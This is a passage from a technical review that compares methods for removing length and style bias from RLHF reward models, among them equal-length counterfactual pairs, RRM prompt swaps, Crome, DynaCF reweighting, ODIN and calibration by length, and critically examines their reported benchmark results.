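The developer can also label the concise version as the winner. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs like this for all five of their factors, always labeling the version with more of the factor as the loser. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and overall performance on RewardBench held up.

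But a label that always favors the same version trains the reward model to prefer that version rather than to be neutral between the two. If the shorter version wins every time, a larger penalty on length always fits the labels better, so the penalty keeps growing for as long as training continues. The number of such pairs and the length of training then matter in the same way as the removal strength α. For lists, the label is wrong on most pairs, because people usually preferred the list.

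### Pairs of equal length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, avoid the problem of labelling a long version against a short one by training only on pairs of similar length. They start from a public collection of 699,000 comparisons and keep those where the preferred response is clearly longer. From these they sample 50,000, and GPT-4o-mini writes two kinds of variants:

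- **Same content, different length.** The rewriter adds or removes filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences, paraphrases, or changes the format, until the response is about as long as its competitor.
- **Same length, different content.** The rewriter drops details, replaces facts, elaborates, or turns figurative language into literal statements.

The paper's extended version (2025) illustrates both kinds of variant with a reply about a singer's albums. The first changes "You're right" to "You're absolutely right, it is indeed true", and the second changes his fourth studio album to his fifth. "About as long" means that both responses fall into the same length bin, out of five with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens.

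Kim and colleagues first use the variants to find biased comparisons. Suppose a reference reward model scores a long response A above a short response B, and A′ has A's content at B's length. If A′ scores below B, the preference has flipped, which suggests that A scored higher because of its length. They call a pair length-biased if more than half of its variants flip the preference, and 23,651 of 49,861 pairs met this criterion.

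Each biased pair then supplies two training comparisons. The reward model learns to score B above A′, so that it prefers the better content when length is equal. It also learns to score A above A″, a variant of A with the same length and supposedly worse content. The final training set has 412,286 such comparisons.

If a reward model already has a length bonus, training on these pairs could leave it in place. Both kinds of training pair contain responses of similar length, so a bonus that depends only on length adds about the same amount to both scores and cancels. Training therefore can't lower the loss by reducing the bonus. Nothing in the pairs would teach such a bonus to a reward model trained from scratch.

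There are also problems with the labels:

- People preferred A in every one of the sampled comparisons. The new label favours B because a reward model's score flipped, and the flip may have happened because shortening A removed some of its content.
- The reference model is OpenLLaMA-3B, a general language model for which the paper describes no preference training. If its reward head was untrained, the flips say little about length bias.
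- Elaboration doesn't make a response worse. In the album example, the elaborated variant names two hit singles that the original left out, yet the training treats variants of this kind as inferior.
- The content check is weak. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of variants apart, then used it to filter the same variants. It rejected only about 1% of them, which isn't surprising for a classifier that had already seen most of them with their labels.

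### What the retrained model learned

The table shows how often each reward model scores the better response higher. The first four columns are the parts of RewardBench. The last column uses only Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
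| Original | 71.8% | 48.5% | 33.4% | 42.0% | 24.9% |
| Original, small adapters trained | 73.2% | 49.6% | 33.2% | 42.7% | 24.8% |
| Original, fully retrained | 49.1% | 51.0% | 52.9% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Trained from the base language model | 46.6% | 49.3% | 50.4% | 48.2% | 50.8% |

Both retrained models are close to 50% in every column, which is what random scores would produce. Kim and colleagues describe the doubling in the last column as a large reduction in length bias without a loss of general performance. The retrained models no longer choose the longer response in three quarters of those pairs, as the original model did, but they have also lost the original's 71.8% on chat. Nothing in the table indicates that a preference for good content has replaced the preference for length.

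On RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, full retraining raised accuracy on factual questions from 36.4% to 46.1%, as one would hope after so many pairs with altered facts. Accuracy on maths fell from 35.0% to 24.4%. The average of the five scores fell slightly, from 29.3% to 27.6%. The paper reports an overall gain, but it gives the original model's average as 25.0%, which doesn't match that model's five scores.

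The adapters are small sets of additional weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed. They did not change the preference for length, which is expected if training on equal-length pairs does nothing to remove a length bonus. Full retraining probably removed the preference by overwriting much of what the model had learned.

The results for policies look better than those for the reward models. Kim and colleagues trained several policies with PPO and compared their responses with those of Llama-2-7B-chat. The length-controlled win rate was 19.0% for the policy trained on the original score and 36% to 37% for those trained on the two retrained scores, whose responses were about half as long. The plain win rate rose less, from 28.5% to between 31% and 33%. Against a stronger opponent, Llama-3.1-8B, the length-controlled rate rose from 7.1% to 12.5% and the plain rate from 8.4% to 9.4%.

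A reward model that barely beats guessing may improve a policy because it has enough signal about facts, or the gain may come mostly from shorter responses. Training a third policy on a score that only measures closeness to the shorter length would distinguish these explanations. Singhal and colleagues' length-only score matched ordinary PPO in 2023, so this control is needed before concluding that the retrained scores reward better content.

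### Swapping the prompts

RRM needs no rewrites. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, combine each prompt with responses to other prompts. For every original comparison they draw two others at random, which gives four off-topic responses and 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't. The one that belongs wins, even if the annotator had rejected it in the original comparison.
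- In six pairs, neither response belongs, and the label is a tie.

The new pairs weaken the link between length and winning. In the original data, the longer response wins about 60% of the time. If the score were only a bonus for length, the best bonus would be log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In the 14 new pairs for each original pair, the longer response wins half the time on average, counting a tie as half a win, so the best bonus for all 15 pairs is 0.03. The new pairs also weaken the link between winning and bold text, stock phrases and other habits, even if nobody has listed them in advance.

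A reward model that reads the prompt could get around this by dropping the length bonus when a response is off-topic and keeping it when both responses fit the prompt, as they nearly always do in use. The experiments suggest that this mostly didn't happen. When the reward model chose among 64 responses, the average length of the chosen one fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on its reasoning section.

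The tied pairs contributed very little. Without them, a policy trained on RRM's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and the length of its responses changed by one character. So most of the benefit must come from the pairs in which the on-topic response wins.

The filtering may explain why. To save computation, Liu and colleagues tested half of the new pairs on the old reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. If the old model favours length, it will tend to be wrong when the off-topic response is longer, so the filter keeps many pairs in which the shorter response is the chosen one. In the final data, chosen responses are slightly shorter on average than rejected ones. Part of RRM's success may therefore come from a mild push against length, in addition to the balance its theory describes.

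These results come from a pairwise model, which takes both responses together as input and outputs a probability. It doesn't compute a separate hidden state for each response, so the head edit described earlier can't be applied to it directly.

### Teaching quality instead of listing nuisances

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach further with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or degrade one quality at a time. For the causal pairs, Crome labels the better version as preferred. For the neutral pairs, it puts two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, as RRM does.

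The neutral pairs include the rewritten answers, which helps correct for length. An improved answer is often longer than the original. It wins under its own question but ties under an unrelated one, so the reward model should learn to reward the added information only where it is relevant.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried ordinary paraphrases as neutral pairs, which are the closest equivalent to verbose and concise versions of one response. They warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the quality of an answer, which would make the tie label wrong. Neutral pairs that use unrelated questions avoid this risk because they need no rewriting, and they scored best on RewardBench. Every kind of neutral pair did better than causal pairs alone.

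With the same 9-billion-parameter language model and the same data, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. The largest improvement over RRM was on safety, from 74.7% to 87.1%. When the reward model scored each response separately instead of comparing pairs, Crome's lead over RRM shrank to two points, and its accuracy on difficult chat questions was 3.3 points lower than RRM's.

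None of these figures measures the effect of length. Part of the gain may come from what Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the causal pairs, had already learned about safe and correct answers. The advantage over RRM fell when the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the pairs, so the quality of the model that writes them matters, but an advantage of 2.6 points remained.

### Giving suspicious comparisons less weight

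DynaCF uses counterfactual pairs to measure the reward model during training and doesn't add them as training examples. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, take the chosen response and apply simple rules that remove headings, bullet points, filler phrases or repeated sentences. In maths and code, the rules must leave every number intact. For each comparison, the current reward model scores the chosen response before and after the change, and the comparison gets a sensitivity

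s = average change in the lead over the rejected response + μ × share of flips

where μ sets how much a flip counts. The weight of the comparison in the training loss is

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 higher than the rejected one, but only 1.1 higher after the filler is removed. Then s is 0.4, and the comparison counts 60% as much as usual. DynaCF repeats the measurement throughout training because the reward model's behavior changes.

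Recomputing the weights matters because weights computed only once can overcorrect. Assume again that the score is only a bonus a for the longer response, that the longer response wins 60% of the time, and that the rules can remove all the extra length. Each comparison that the longer response wins then has weight 1 − a. Training settles where e^a = 1.5(1 − a), which gives a ≈ 0.19 instead of 0.41. The bonus can't disappear, because the weights return to 1 as it shrinks. If the developer computed the weights once, with the bonus at 0.41, and kept them fixed, training would end at about −0.11, a penalty on length.

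Fixed weights did lower accuracy in the experiments, although the experiments don't test this explanation for it. On RM-Bench-Hard, a Qwen3-4B reward model scored 41.3% with ordinary training, 38.5% with weights computed before training, and 50.0% with DynaCF. DynaCF left accuracy on the easy part almost unchanged (91.3% and 91.1%), so the gain doesn't seem to come from a new penalty on elaborate style. The second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on the hard part.

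Liu and colleagues also tried adding the shortened and simplified responses as training examples, labelled as better than the rejected response. The average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on how heavily these examples were weighted. Both figures are still above the 71.9% from ordinary training. This is only weak evidence against training on counterfactual pairs in general, because the differences are small and the examples weren't labelled as ties between two versions of the same response.

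DynaCF can discount sound judgements, and this may not show up in accuracy. If an annotator chose a response because its headings made it easier to follow, removing them will lower the score for a good reason, but DynaCF will still give that comparison less weight. Its length rule applies only when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, so a comparison never loses weight for length when the shorter response wins.

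### Separating the factor inside the network

A developer can add a term to the training loss that keeps the factor out of the representation, rather than change the data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* groups responses by a factor such as length and penalises the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the groups' representations. This compares whole distributions, so it can catch a difference in spread that removing the mean difference would miss. But like any method that requires the representation to be independent of length on natural data, it removes some information about quality if longer responses really are better on average.

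Yang and colleagues' factored representation divides the hidden state into a part that the reward head uses and a part meant to hold the nuisance factors. The division alone doesn't guarantee that each factor ends up in the right part. Such a guarantee requires assumptions, and the proofs behind RRM and Crome show how strong they have to be.

Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary comparisons can't always reveal whether an artefact influences the label, using the case where artefact and quality are perfectly correlated. They claim that adding the swapped prompts removes the influence, but their argument covers only the added pairs. The original comparisons stay in the training set, where the chosen response is still longer about 60% of the time, so the influence is reduced but not removed.

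Srivastava and colleagues prove that training on causal pairs recovers the true reward, with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of nuisance features. In their idealised setting, every attribute is either present or absent, the true reward is a simple polynomial of the causal attributes, and each rewrite is a perfect counterfactual. They also assume that no nuisance feature is a consequence of a causal one, though they accept in discussing neutral pairs that such consequences occur. Length violates this assumption, because adding a missing explanation makes a response longer, so the theorem can't guarantee that Crome removes a preference for length.

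### Using nothing but the length

The simplest corrections need only scores and lengths. ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains two heads on the same network and adds their outputs. Training encourages one head to correlate with length and the other not to, and only the second is used to train the policy. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained on ODIN's labels gave responses of 1,559 characters, compared with 2,416 for an ordinary reward model and 1,723 for RRM. The length-controlled win rate was 48.3% with ODIN, 33.5% with the ordinary model and 52.5% with RRM. Without length control, ODIN's win rate was 37.1%, lower than the ordinary model's 41.1% and RRM's 43.3%.

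Kim and colleagues found that ODIN did much worse. Its length-controlled win rate was 12.2% in their main test, below that of the policy before PPO. This comparison is weak evidence about the method, because they trained the ODIN policy with different software from the others, and the learning rates given in their text and table differ by a factor of ten.

Post-hoc calibration leaves the reward model as it is. It estimates the average score g(L) of responses of about length L and subtracts it:

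r' = r − g(L)

The curve g doesn't have to be a straight line, so the calibration can remove a bonus for medium-length answers, which the mean difference might miss. The method doesn't require access to the network's weights, so it also works with a reward model available only as an online service.

A curve fitted to all prompts together can mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of length, because some prompts call for long answers and a model may happen to give high scores to every response to those prompts. The developer can avoid this by comparing responses within each prompt.

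A more basic problem remains even with a perfect curve, because it can't distinguish padding from information. Take a reward model that only counts facts, and a collection in which answers average one fact per ten words. Then g(L) = L/10, and the calibration does the following:

| Answer | Facts | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Thorough | 30 | 300 | 30 | 0 |
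| Padded | 3 | 300 | 3 | −27 |

The original score had no length bias. The correction gives the brief and thorough answers the same score, and gives the padded answer a lower score than the brief one, although both contain the same facts. With counterfactual pairs, the developer would have found that padding had no effect on the original score and left the model unchanged.

This kind of damage also occurs in real reward models. The regression method that Shinoda and colleagues used for comparison made FsfairX prefer short responses instead of long ones.

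### Data, cost and access

| Method | Data it needs | Access and cost | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | A few hundred counterfactual pairs | Hidden states and head weights; no training | Any quality that shares the removed direction |
| Equal-length pairs (Kim and colleagues) | About 945,000 rewrites of 50,000 comparisons | All weights; full training | Any ability, since every weight can change |
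| Prompt swaps (RRM) | Only existing comparisons | Full training on about 3.4 times as many pairs | Reasoning, which lost four points |
| Causal and neutral pairs (Crome) | Rewrites that improve or degrade one quality | Full training and a capable rewriter | Judgements on which the rewriter is wrong |
| Reweighting (DynaCF) | Simple rule-based edits of chosen responses | Training with adapters, at about 12% extra cost | Genuine preferences about presentation |
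| Calibration by length | Scores and lengths | No access to weights; almost free | The reward for information that takes space |

A mistake is also easier to fix after removing a direction than after retraining. A developer who removes the wrong direction can restore the old head at once and try a different strength in seconds. After retraining, it is harder to tell which of many changes made the model worse, and each new attempt requires another training run. But retraining can correct a preference that depends on the prompt, which removing a single global direction can't.

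Direct comparisons are scarce. In the BiasReducer experiments, editing the head beat fine-tuning on rewrites, but the benchmarks mostly favour the plainer response. A fairer comparison would use the same verbosity pairs to compute a projection and to train with tie labels, then test both models on new padded responses and on pairs where the longer response contains more information. The first test would show how much of the bias remains, and the second would show whether the models still reward useful detail.
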